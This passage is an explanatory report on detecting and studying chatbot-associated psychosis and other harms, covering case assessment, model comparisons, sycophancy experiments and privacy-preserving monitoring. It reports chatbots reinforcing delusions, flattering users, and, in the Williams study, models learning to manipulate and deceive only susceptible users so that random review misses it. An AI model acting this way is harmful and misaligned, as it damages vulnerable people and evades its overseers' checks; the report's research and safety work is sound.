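4. **Where does the background rate come from?** It should come from people with similar diagnoses, ages and habits, and the result should survive a change of comparison group.
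5. **How wide is the interval?** Be wary if removing two or three cases would erase the signal.
6. **What else changed at the same time?** Look for news coverage, a lawsuit, a new report form, a classifier update or an influx of new users.
7. **How many flagged cases has a person checked?** Ask for the error rate among conversations that the classifier did not flag as well.
8. **How many times, and in how many groups, did anyone look?** The count should include the analyses that found nothing.
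9. **Does the same method find "harm" where there can't be any?** If it also links the chatbot to broken toes, the comparison is at fault.

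## Finding out whether the chatbot is the cause and who else is at risk

When a rise in harm looks real, a monitoring programme still has to establish whether the chatbot contributed and, if so, whether people outside the sentinel group are in danger. These questions need different evidence, because a chatbot could have helped make Ms. A ill and still be harmless to nearly everyone else. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which asks whether AI-associated psychosis should count as a distinct illness, treats the causal link as not yet established.

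### Judging a single case

When a doctor suspects a drug reaction, assessors ask whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, whether anything else could explain them, whether they eased when the patient stopped, and whether they returned when the patient started again. *Clinical assessment*, a guide from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish body that works with the WHO on drug safety, describes a standard system for grading single reports. A link is "certain" only if nothing else can explain the symptoms. It is "possible" if the timing fits but another drug or an illness could also be responsible.

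Ms. A's delusions came, went and returned with her use of ChatGPT, which seems to suggest that the chatbot caused them. But the case report by Pierre and colleagues shows that several other things changed at the same times.

| | First episode | Recovery | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | In use | Stopped | In use |
| Encouraging replies | Many | None | Few |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it |
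| Sleep | Very short | Helped by a sedative | Short, after air travel |
| Antipsychotic | None | Taking it | Stopped |

Ms. A's chatbot use, stimulant use and lost sleep started and stopped together, so we can't tell from her recovery and relapse which of them was the cause. Only the chatbot's encouraging replies followed a different pattern. She evidently didn't need them to relapse, although the first episode may have left her more prone to a second.

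The Naranjo scale, a widely used ten-question checklist for suspected drug reactions, assigns points to these judgements. This is one reasonable scoring of her case, first with the chatbot as the suspected cause and then with the stimulant.

| Question | Chatbot | Stimulant |
|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | 0 | +1 |
| Did the symptoms follow exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Did they ease when exposure stopped? | +1 | +1 |
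| Did they return with exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused them? | −1 | −1 |
| Is there objective evidence of the symptoms? | +1 | +1 |
| Four other questions (such as blood levels) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

A score of 5 to 8 means "probable", so the chatbot and the stimulant both count as probable causes, with the stimulant scoring slightly higher. But because everything changed at once, it seems fairer to give the chatbot no points for the recovery and relapse, which lowers its score to 2, or only "possible".

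Unlike a packet of pills, a chat log can record where an idea came from. Ms. A had only just started using ChatGPT when she asked about a digital version of her brother, so the idea was hers. She also gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but then told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life. So ChatGPT probably didn't start the belief, but it did make the belief seem more plausible to her as she was forming it.

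Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, similarly identifies drugs as the cause and gives the chatbot a secondary role.

Doctors can rarely find out whether a chatbot caused a patient's episode by asking the patient to use it again, since another episode could be dangerous. They can learn more by looking at many cases together. For a series of similar reports, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These include whether harm increases with exposure, whether different observers find the same link and whether experiments support it.

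### Four roles for a chatbot

"Did the chatbot cause this?" can mean several things. *Characterizing the spiral* summarises a typology by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous, which distinguishes four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, explains the roles in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). The last column of the table is an inference from these descriptions.

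| Role | Example | Likely outcome without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst: triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | A person who was unlikely to fall ill starts using a chatbot and develops delusions | No psychosis |
| Amplifier: worsens an existing illness | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in a fake romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and withdraws from people | A milder illness, or no relapse |
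| Co-author: helps to develop a story that leads to risky action | Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill the Queen, confides in a chatbot that supports his plan | Perhaps the same delusion, but no action |
| Object: becomes the subject of a delusion | A person who is developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers | The same illness, with a different subject |

A chatbot can play several roles in one case. Ms. A had no history of psychosis, which suggests that ChatGPT was a catalyst, but in her second episode she believed it was "phishing" her and taking over her phone, which made it the object of her delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia who, according to a relative, stopped her medication after a chatbot told her that she wasn't schizophrenic. That chatbot was both amplifier and co-author. Taking it away afterwards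 would not have undone the harm unless she also resumed her medication.

The roles matter for early warning because each implies a different risk to other people. A chatbot that is only the object of a delusion may have harmed nobody. An amplifier is dangerous to people who are already ill. Only cases where the chatbot was a catalyst are direct evidence of danger to people with no history of psychosis. This role is the hardest to prove because press reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia, and people who use a chatbot all night also lose sleep and see fewer friends, which could contribute to psychosis.

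Torous expected a wave of patients when the press began to cover AI psychosis, but it never came, and he considers catalyst cases very rare. The Vanderbilt records also suggest they are rare, with only 3 among 28 cases. Neither observation is decisive. Torous notes that patients don't arrive at hospital saying that AI caused their illness, but that doesn't rule AI out as a cause, because patients taking rofecoxib didn't blame the painkiller either.

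### Whether the timing points to GPT-4o

Cases of AI-associated psychosis cluster after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and reports surged after the sycophantic update of April 2025. GPT-4o could explain this pattern, but so could growth in chatbot use and public awareness.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt documented about 4.5 times as many cases per month after GPT-4o's release as before it, an increase too large to be chance. But Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots every week rose about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. If use among Vanderbilt's patients grew at a similar rate, it could explain the whole increase, even without counting the effect of doctors finding more cases because they had begun to ask about chatbots.

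Comparisons could separate these explanations. Newspaper coverage should increase reports about every chatbot, whereas an update to ChatGPT should mainly affect reports about ChatGPT. Suppose monthly reports of delusions rise from 10 to 40 for ChatGPT and from 5 to 10 for its rivals, while their user numbers grow equally fast. Publicity and user growth would explain a doubling, but ChatGPT's further doubling would need another explanation. Researchers could also count patients who have delusions about AI but don't use chatbots. Vanderbilt had 28 such patients. If their number rose just as steeply, the cause would more likely be AI's place in the culture than anything a chatbot wrote.

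In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024, not the later sycophantic version, and found that it already strongly reinforced delusions in long conversations. Yet reports of such cases remained infrequent for about a year. The researchers suggest that later updates, which made the model more sycophantic and more personal, may have turned an existing weakness into a clinical problem. They call the timing "suggestive" but can't say whether cases surged or people just started noticing them.

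### Giving different chatbots the same conversation

A simulated user can help because researchers can keep the person constant and change only the chatbot. Nicholls and colleagues began with a 116-turn conversation (about 30,000 tokens) between GPT-5 and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. GPT-5 went along with him. By the end, it had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

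The researchers then gave this history to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side, and added a new message from Lee, such as one proposing to stop his psychiatric medication. They tested each of 12 messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, and another four with the full history only. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or referring Lee to a doctor.

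| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

A long history affected the models differently. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation got longer, apparently because the history gave them more evidence that Lee was unwell. A test that used only his latest message would have underestimated both the danger of GPT-4o and the safety of the other two models.

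This is good evidence that dangerous replies depend on the product and are not an unavoidable response to an ill person, since Lee's words were identical each time. But it can't show that such replies make anyone ill, because no real patient read them. It is also based on one invented conversation and, almost always, a single reply from each model to each message.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models and for using a script that adapted as the conversation went along. The second objection matters less than it might seem, because the researcher improvised while creating the conversation but then gave all five models the same finished transcript.

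Conversation history may matter so much because chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they've already said. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that in delusional conversations, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain the delusion than its agreement with the user did. If that's right, making a chatbot less flattering would solve only part of the problem. Starting a new conversation might also help, if the chatbot had no access to the old one.

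Stanford researchers used real conversations for a test called DelusionEval. They replayed users' transcripts up to a given message and had other models write the next reply. Every model tested produced less delusional, sycophantic and harmful material than the original chatbot, though none avoided it altogether. The newer models aren't necessarily safer, because the transcripts came from people who had suffered delusions. The original replies were therefore probably unusually bad, and even the same chatbot might have done better on a second try.

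### Turning 18 cases into 2,160 scenarios

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) examined whether the failures in known cases could happen to other kinds of people. They collected 18 real cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, a language model extracted what the chatbot had done and what followed, and a model then wrote five new scenarios with the same pattern for each of 24 groups defined by age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160.

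One of the real cases involved a 35-year-old man who became attached to a chatbot and turned violent when he felt he had lost it. In one scenario based on this case, a teenager argues with his carers about limits on his devices, and the chatbot treats their rules as unjust control.

Four models replied to the simulated users, whose condition worsened over three to five clinical stages. Another model judged each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, and classed 53% as making harm less likely, 37% as making it more likely and 10% as making no difference. The four models tended to do worse with elderly users than with users of other ages, and better with users on low and middle incomes than with wealthy ones.

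These figures don't measure how often harm occurs in real use, because every user in the study was heading for a crisis. The study also can't show that chatbots caused the decline, because the researchers planned the decline and chose cases in which they already believed a chatbot had contributed. It is useful for suggesting where to look for harm. For example, if models behave worst towards the elderly, a watch list based on the best-known victims, many of them young men, would be a poor guide to who is at risk.

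### Who else might be at risk

If a chatbot does harm susceptible users, there are three possibilities for everyone else:

- **The same harm in a milder form.** Sycophantic replies strengthen false beliefs in most people, but only the most susceptible become deluded, as the threshold model predicts.
- **Harm confined to a subgroup.** Other users are safe at any realistic exposure, as most patients are with abacavir.
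- **Different harms in different groups.** Some users become deluded while others grow lonelier or lose confidence in their own judgement. A programme that counted only delusions would miss the rest.

These can all be true of one product, because each concerns a particular harm.

### What happened to simulated healthy users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between vulnerable and healthy users. Its test, SIM-VAIL, combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as approval for a risky plan or agreement that nothing is wrong. The test ran each of the 30 resulting profiles with each of nine models three times, producing 810 conversations of up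 to ten turns.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and try to draw out unsafe replies. Another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis and mania, and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Weilnhammer and colleagues then repeated the test with a psychologically healthy adult who wanted the same six things. Each model had 18 of these conversations, compared to 90 with vulnerable users. The scores were significantly lower (p < 0.001), and the researchers conclude that the risks are specific to vulnerable users and not a general property of chatbots.

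That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A statistically significant difference can be large or small. If the chatbot's responses scored an average of 4 with vulnerable users and 1 with healthy users, the risk would be confined to vulnerable users. If they scored 3 with healthy users, most of the same behaviour would be reaching everyone. Healthy users also give a chatbot fewer chances to go wrong. Someone who isn't paranoid has no paranoid belief for it to confirm, so a model that agrees with everything may look safe with them.

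SIM-VAIL measured how chatbots behave, not how their behaviour affects people. It shows that vulnerable users may be exposed to worse replies, but simulated users cannot show whether the same reply harms vulnerable people more than other people.

The size of the difference must also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 with vulnerable users, so it could hardly have treated healthy users better. The next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Because Claude had also played the users and scored the replies, the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.90 but was still the lowest. A sentinel group of vulnerable users would therefore have much more harm to detect with some products than with others.

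SIM-VAIL also tested whether the chatbot and the user each push the other to escalate. In the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer pointed out that a chatbot might get worse as a conversation goes on, whatever the user writes. In response, the researchers took the first seriously concerning reply in each of several hundred conversations, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply scored about 0.7 points lower than it did without the change, and the fifth about 0.4 points lower. Softening the user's previous message also made the chatbot's reply safer. The danger therefore depends on what both sides write, but the simulated users were told to keep pushing, so they are a poor guide to how real users would react to the safer reply.

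Clinicians who rated a sample of the exchanges agreed with the automated scores (a correlation of 0.49) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.41), which wasn't very well. The University of Oxford warns against treating the results as rates in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail.

### Milder effects on ordinary people

Experiments on real people can show whether sycophancy affects users who aren't ill. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

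The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people. In one of them, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one more willing to disagree. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The effects remained after the researchers accounted for participants' demographics and familiarity with AI.

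This is the best evidence for a milder form of the same harm. The participants weren't chosen for any vulnerability, the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and a single conversation moved people's beliefs in the direction one would fear in a patient with delusions. But being too sure of yourself in a quarrel with your sister is very different from believing that your dead brother is sending you messages. The experiment shows that flattery can strengthen ordinary convictions, but not that more of it would eventually make a healthy person psychotic. It also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

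*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, gives some evidence that harm in real use comes in degrees. It looked for signs of disempowerment, in which a chatbot may distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values or lead the user to act in ways that don't reflect those values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Nicholls and colleagues note that this is similar to OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, though the definitions differ. Mild potential for disempowerment was far more common, at around one conversation in 50 to 70.

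Mild cases should outnumber severe ones if everyone is affected to some degree, but also if only vulnerable users are affected and most of them only slightly. So we can't tell which explanation is right from the ratio, or from the study's finding that risk rose with the user's vulnerability. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for disempowerment, just as Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them. Approval is therefore a poor guide to harm among ordinary users too.

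### Models that learn to target vulnerable users

A chatbot can also learn to behave badly towards only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained fairly small language models to win approval from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-like conversations and requests for advice. Only some of these users would reward manipulative or harmful replies.

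The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users who were susceptible to it. One told a recovering methamphetamine addict to take a small dose to get through his week. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved properly with the other 98%. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

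This result supports the view that the harm is confined to a subgroup, which gives a different reason to watch vulnerable users than the threshold model does. Suppose the model behaves badly in half of its conversations with the vulnerable 2%. If company reviewers read 500 random conversations, they would expect to find five bad ones, which they could easily dismiss as odd mistakes. If they read 500 conversations with vulnerable users, they would expect to find about 250. Watching the sentinel group would reveal a fault in the model that is easy to miss in a random sample, even though it wouldn't predict harm to the other 98%.

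It's uncertain how far this applies to commercial chatbots, because the researchers trained their models heavily on feedback from simulated users and included few of the other goals a company would. But the incentive does exist in commercial training, since OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training before the sycophantic update.

### Different harms for different people

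The SIM-VAIL results suggest that both the type and amount of harm vary with the user's vulnerability. With users prone to mania or psychosis, the chatbots' failures tended to involve stigma and support for harming other people. With depressed, obsessive-compulsive or insecurely attached users, they tended to involve encouraging dependence and avoidance. A programme that checked only for delusions would detect the problems of only some of these groups.

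Among ordinary users, the harm may have nothing to do with false beliefs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and about 84% used it mostly for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

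Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of asking a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Stopping had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

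The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. Zhao and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, and studies that find a much smaller effect than they were designed to detect tend to overestimate it. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though correcting for this gave similar results. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which may have influenced how they described their social lives.

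People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from stopping, but people who used it for more hours a day did not. If this holds up, long-standing users would be a better sentinel group for loneliness than the heaviest users, who would give no special warning of it.

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. It was the research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that some OpenAI staff had considered too weak to act on. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

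The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. People who become attached to others more easily tended to end up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it.

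The researchers assigned each person's voice and topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so the link with heavy use may be reverse causation. Olisaeloka and colleagues raise the same possibility for psychosis, where an existing vulnerability could lead to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. Everyone in the Fang experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have felt without one. The deactivation experiment is better evidence that ordinary use increases loneliness, but the Fang experiment is a reason to look for larger effects among people who attach easily or trust readily.

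None of these studies measured the same outcome in both susceptible and ordinary people. The case reports concern delusions, Cheng's experiments concern quarrels, and the deactivation experiment concerns loneliness. To find out whether delusions among patients are a warning for everyone, researchers could randomly assign consenting adults to a more or less sycophantic chatbot for several weeks and measure how firmly they hold unusual beliefs. The participants would need to range from very sceptical to somewhat prone to magical thinking, with none at high risk of psychosis. If the more sycophantic chatbot strengthened such beliefs a little in the sceptics and more in the others, the patients' delusions would be a warning for everyone. If the sceptics didn't change at all, even after many hours, the delusions would probably be a warning only for people like Ms. A.

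## Watching without stigmatizing or exposing users

If chatbots turned out to endanger mainly people prone to psychosis, doctors would want to know, but so might employers and insurers. American health officials faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when AIDS was new and they tracked it by the kinds of people who had it.

### The AIDS risk groups

In June 1981 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency, reported a rare pneumonia in five gay men in Los Angeles. Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS*, recall that CDC staff were already uneasy because doctors had begun requesting a drug for this pneumonia for patients with no known cause of weak immunity. CDC was the drug's only American source.

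Grouping the patients helped investigators work out how the disease spread. They compared 50 gay men who had it with other gay men of the same age, race and city, and found that the patients tended to be much more sexually active. Then people with haemophilia fell ill. They depended on a clotting treatment made from the pooled plasma of more than 1,000 donors, so the disease probably also spread through blood. By March 1983, two months before French researchers described the virus, officials could tell people how to avoid catching it. Curran and Jaffe, who both worked on the response, consider that advice essentially correct in retrospect.

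CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (1982) described another group, 34 Haitians living in five states. None of the 23 men questioned reported sex with men, and only one of 26 patients had a history of injecting drugs. This was a valuable clue, because sex between men and women eventually explained most of these cases. But at the time nobody knew of anything the patients had in common besides being Haitian, so their nationality became the label. CDC's *Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* (1983) listed recent Haitian immigrants among the people at increased risk and asked everyone in the listed groups not to give blood, though it acknowledged that many of them were in little danger.

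The public paid less attention to that caveat. People spoke of a "Four-H Club" of homosexuals, haemophiliacs, heroin users and Haitians. Haitians were the only group included because of their nationality, according to the history website Not Even Past. They made up just 3% of American cases by February 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reason Sought for Disease Among Island's People*. A Miami psychiatrist told the newspaper that a teenager had killed himself after his girlfriend and friends found out he was Haitian. When researchers tested a comparison group of Haitian Americans, 5% had antibodies to the virus, so 19 out of 20 faced the stigma without being infected.

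The labels also misled people about who was in danger. Haverkos (2019), a former CDC investigator, quotes an account in which parasitologists at first thought the Haitians' infections were peculiar to malnourished refugees. Curran and Jaffe recall that the press and politicians paid relatively little attention during the first year, when "gay plague" was a common name for the disease. Gay men's illness was an early warning for many other people, but the name made it easy for them to think the disease didn't concern them.

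US health agencies were slow to stop treating Haitians as an AIDS risk group. In March 1985 a CDC adviser told the Los Angeles Times that Haitians would remain a risk group until statistics proved otherwise. Weeks later the CDC stopped listing them separately because new evidence pointed to transmission through heterosexual sex and contaminated needles, according to its *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (1985). It still asked Haitian immigrants not to give blood. In April 1990 tens of thousands of people marched in New York against the FDA's ban on Haitian donors, according to the National Institutes of Health. In focus groups for *Bon bagay (good stuff)*, some four decades after the first cases, Haitians and Haitian Americans still described how the label had marginalized them.

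UNAIDS (2024), the United Nations programme on HIV, tells its staff to avoid the phrase "high-risk groups". For people "most at risk", it advises describing the behaviour that exposes them to the virus, such as sex work with low condom use. *HIV Terminology Appropriate Language Guidelines* (2020) adds that "high-risk group" may imply that everyone else is safe.

Curran and Jaffe acknowledge the stigma but still believe it was necessary to report the cases as "Haitian entrants". They are probably right that doctors needed to hear about 34 unexplained cases. But investigators can record a trait that patients share and tell doctors about it without presenting it to the public as the source of the danger.

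### Objections to watching chatbot users

AIDS surveillance relied on doctors' diagnoses, but a chatbot company would have to infer illness from private conversations. It would often be wrong, because most of the people a classifier flags in a general population aren't ill. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support and found that these users expected more privacy than the law gives them. Some confided in a chatbot because no person was listening, and one said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot."

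Monitoring might drive vulnerable users away. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that some people who have been suicidal avoid helplines because they fear being put in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Chatbot users might likewise be less frank if they thought a message could lead to a police visit. This is only an analogy, and the size of the effect is unknown. But it would harm the monitoring as well as the users, because the people who held back would be the ones a programme most needed to hear from.

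A "high risk" label can also stay on an account after the user's state has changed. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every 100 people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The label would therefore mislead anyone who took it as a prediction. It could also reach an insurer or a former spouse through a data breach, the sale of the company or a court case.

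Another worry is that a sentinel programme uses some people for the safety of others. In the threshold example, Ann gains nothing if the company waits for her to fall ill and then fixes the chatbot in time to protect Ben. In an extreme precedent from medicine, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Outrage over that study led Congress to set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report.

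### What a programme owes the people it watches

Refusing to look wouldn't solve these problems. The company would still store the conversations, and the chatbot would go on harming people unnoticed. OpenAI's failure to look for distress in early 2025 didn't protect the privacy of users who were losing touch with reality. According to *Taking origins into account in medical reasoning in infectious and tropical diseases*, the four group labels also fed discrimination in France during the AIDS epidemic. The authorities responded by making the at-risk groups less visible, so the health problems of some of them were poorly understood.

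Fear of deterring people is a stronger argument against intervening in individual cases than against measuring harm. No one can use a weekly count to send an ambulance to a user's home if the count can't be traced to individuals, but users who don't believe that could still be deterred.

The worry about using people is harder to answer. It means that a programme must benefit the people it watches, and the team must help them when it sees danger. A team that follows a panel of volunteers should decide before it starts who will respond to a crisis, and at what hours. If three members develop delusions after an update, the team should immediately offer the whole panel the old model. Waiting until the count is statistically significant would be wrong, even though switching people back sooner would weaken the evidence.

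Attempts to help can also harm users. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience of suicidal crises that emergency intervention is often fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. They also warn that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may abandon someone in crisis. While they are well, panel members could decide how the team should respond in a crisis, for example by naming a friend or doctor to call.

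The duty is different when a company monitors anonymous data, because a team that sees only totals can't contact individual users. Users benefit from this monitoring only if the company fixes the product quickly. The chatbot can still respond to a person in danger during the conversation, without anyone recording that person as ill.

### Design choices that reduce the harm

A programme can follow the UNAIDS advice by describing risky interactions rather than risky people. "Conversations in which the chatbot confirms that the user is being followed" is a better category than "paranoid users" because it identifies something the company can fix and doesn't imply that other users are safe. It also doesn't require a diagnosis. OpenAI's safety tools flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks without one.

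Changing the wording has limits. Heroin users and gay men were included in the "Four-H Club" because of what they did, and the public stigmatized them anyway, so "heavy night-time user" could become an insult too. Some harm also depends on how a particular patient reads an innocent-looking reply, and a programme can't detect that harm without knowing something about the patient.

The company should keep its measurement of harm across all users separate from any system that acts on individuals. The measurement team could receive a random sample of conversations without account names and publish only totals. A separate crisis system could respond within the conversation, without access to the measurement team's labels. The separation can't be absolute, because a reviewer may read a message from someone in immediate danger. For these cases, the company could give each conversation a code that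 only the crisis team can match to an account, and record each match.

For more detailed work, researchers can ask for volunteers. Eight of the participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study kept a diary of their chatbot use for four weeks and could choose whether to share transcripts. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found that most of those with delusions believed the chatbot was sentient. A sample that small can't show how common a harm is, but it can show researchers what to look for. Donated transcripts can also expose other people. A man who shares his conversations may reveal his sister's diagnosis, for example, so researchers should remove such details before anyone else reads them.

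People who have lived through a crisis should help design the programme because they may know things its designers don't. In early 1982, a member of the gay community in Los Angeles approached a CDC investigator about a possible sexual link between early AIDS cases. The investigator and a colleague investigated 13 cases and found that nine of the patients had had sex with another patient. Partnership on AI invited people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm to its March 2026 workshop, along with clinicians and staff from AI companies. People with that experience might notice, for example, that a well-meant check-in message reads like a threat to send them to hospital.

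Finally, the company should limit who can read the data, how long it keeps them and what it uses them for. Advertisers would pay for a list of lonely, sleepless users, and a life insurer would pay for a list of suicidal ones. A binding ban on using the data for advertising, insurance or pricing would protect users better than a promise in a privacy policy, which the company can later remove. Deleting transcripts after a few months limits the damage from a breach but makes slow harms harder to investigate. To help with that, the company can keep the weekly totals for longer and ask volunteers for permission to keep their transcripts.

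### How Clio summarizes conversations

Software can find patterns in millions of conversations without showing them to human readers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to do this with conversations between people and Claude. It works in stages:

1. A language model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
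2. The software groups conversations with similar notes into clusters.
3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A final model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Analysts then browse the clusters on a map, where they can colour them by how fast they are growing. They don't have to know in advance what they are looking for, which helps when a harm is new. In a test, Clio categorized 19,476 invented conversations with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

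Tamkin and colleagues used four privacy layers (the two instructions to omit private details, the minimum cluster size and the final check) because formal guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. Their audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but a sample that size can't rule out rare leaks. Using invented medical chats and their own copy of Clio, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can sometimes get medical details past all the layers. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. An outside audit for the pilot failed to identify any user, though Annamalai and colleagues don't think it ruled out their kind of attack.

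Clio also shows that company policy determines whether a tool for studying a population is used to act on individuals. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, and then banned them. Few people would object to that, but a company could trace a cluster of suicidal users in the same way.

Clio's main weakness for early warning is its minimum cluster size. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts, and a new kind of delusion affects five users this month, with the number doubling every month. Clio would discard the cluster for more than three months, even if it analysed every conversation. If it analysed one user in 100, the cluster would not appear until about 5,000 people were affected.

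### Adding noise to a count

A newer system, *Urania* (2025), summarizes conversations with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. This method, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell from it whether any particular person's data was included.

A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that a company counted Ms. A among its users in distress. If ε is 1, seeing the published count can raise the neighbour's confidence to 73% at most. A smaller ε protects her better but requires more noise.

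Suppose a company counts 30 users in distress this week, and each user can add at most one to the count. The company adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. Here both are 1, so the scale is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The company might publish 29 or 31, and the figure will be within three of the true count 95% of the time.

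The noise added to protect privacy matters little for a count of 30, since chance alone makes such a count vary by about √30, or 5.5, from week to week. But the added noise stays the same size however small the group is, so it distorts the counts for small subgroups most.

| True count | Noise as a share of the count | Ordinary week-to-week variation | Variation with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
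| 3,000 | 0.05% | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| 30 | 5% | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 141% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If the 30 users include three teenagers with bipolar disorder, the added noise could easily make the published figure for them one or five, so a real doubling from three to six would be hard to see. Small, susceptible groups like this are the main ones a sentinel programme is meant to watch, but reducing the noise for them would weaken their privacy protection.

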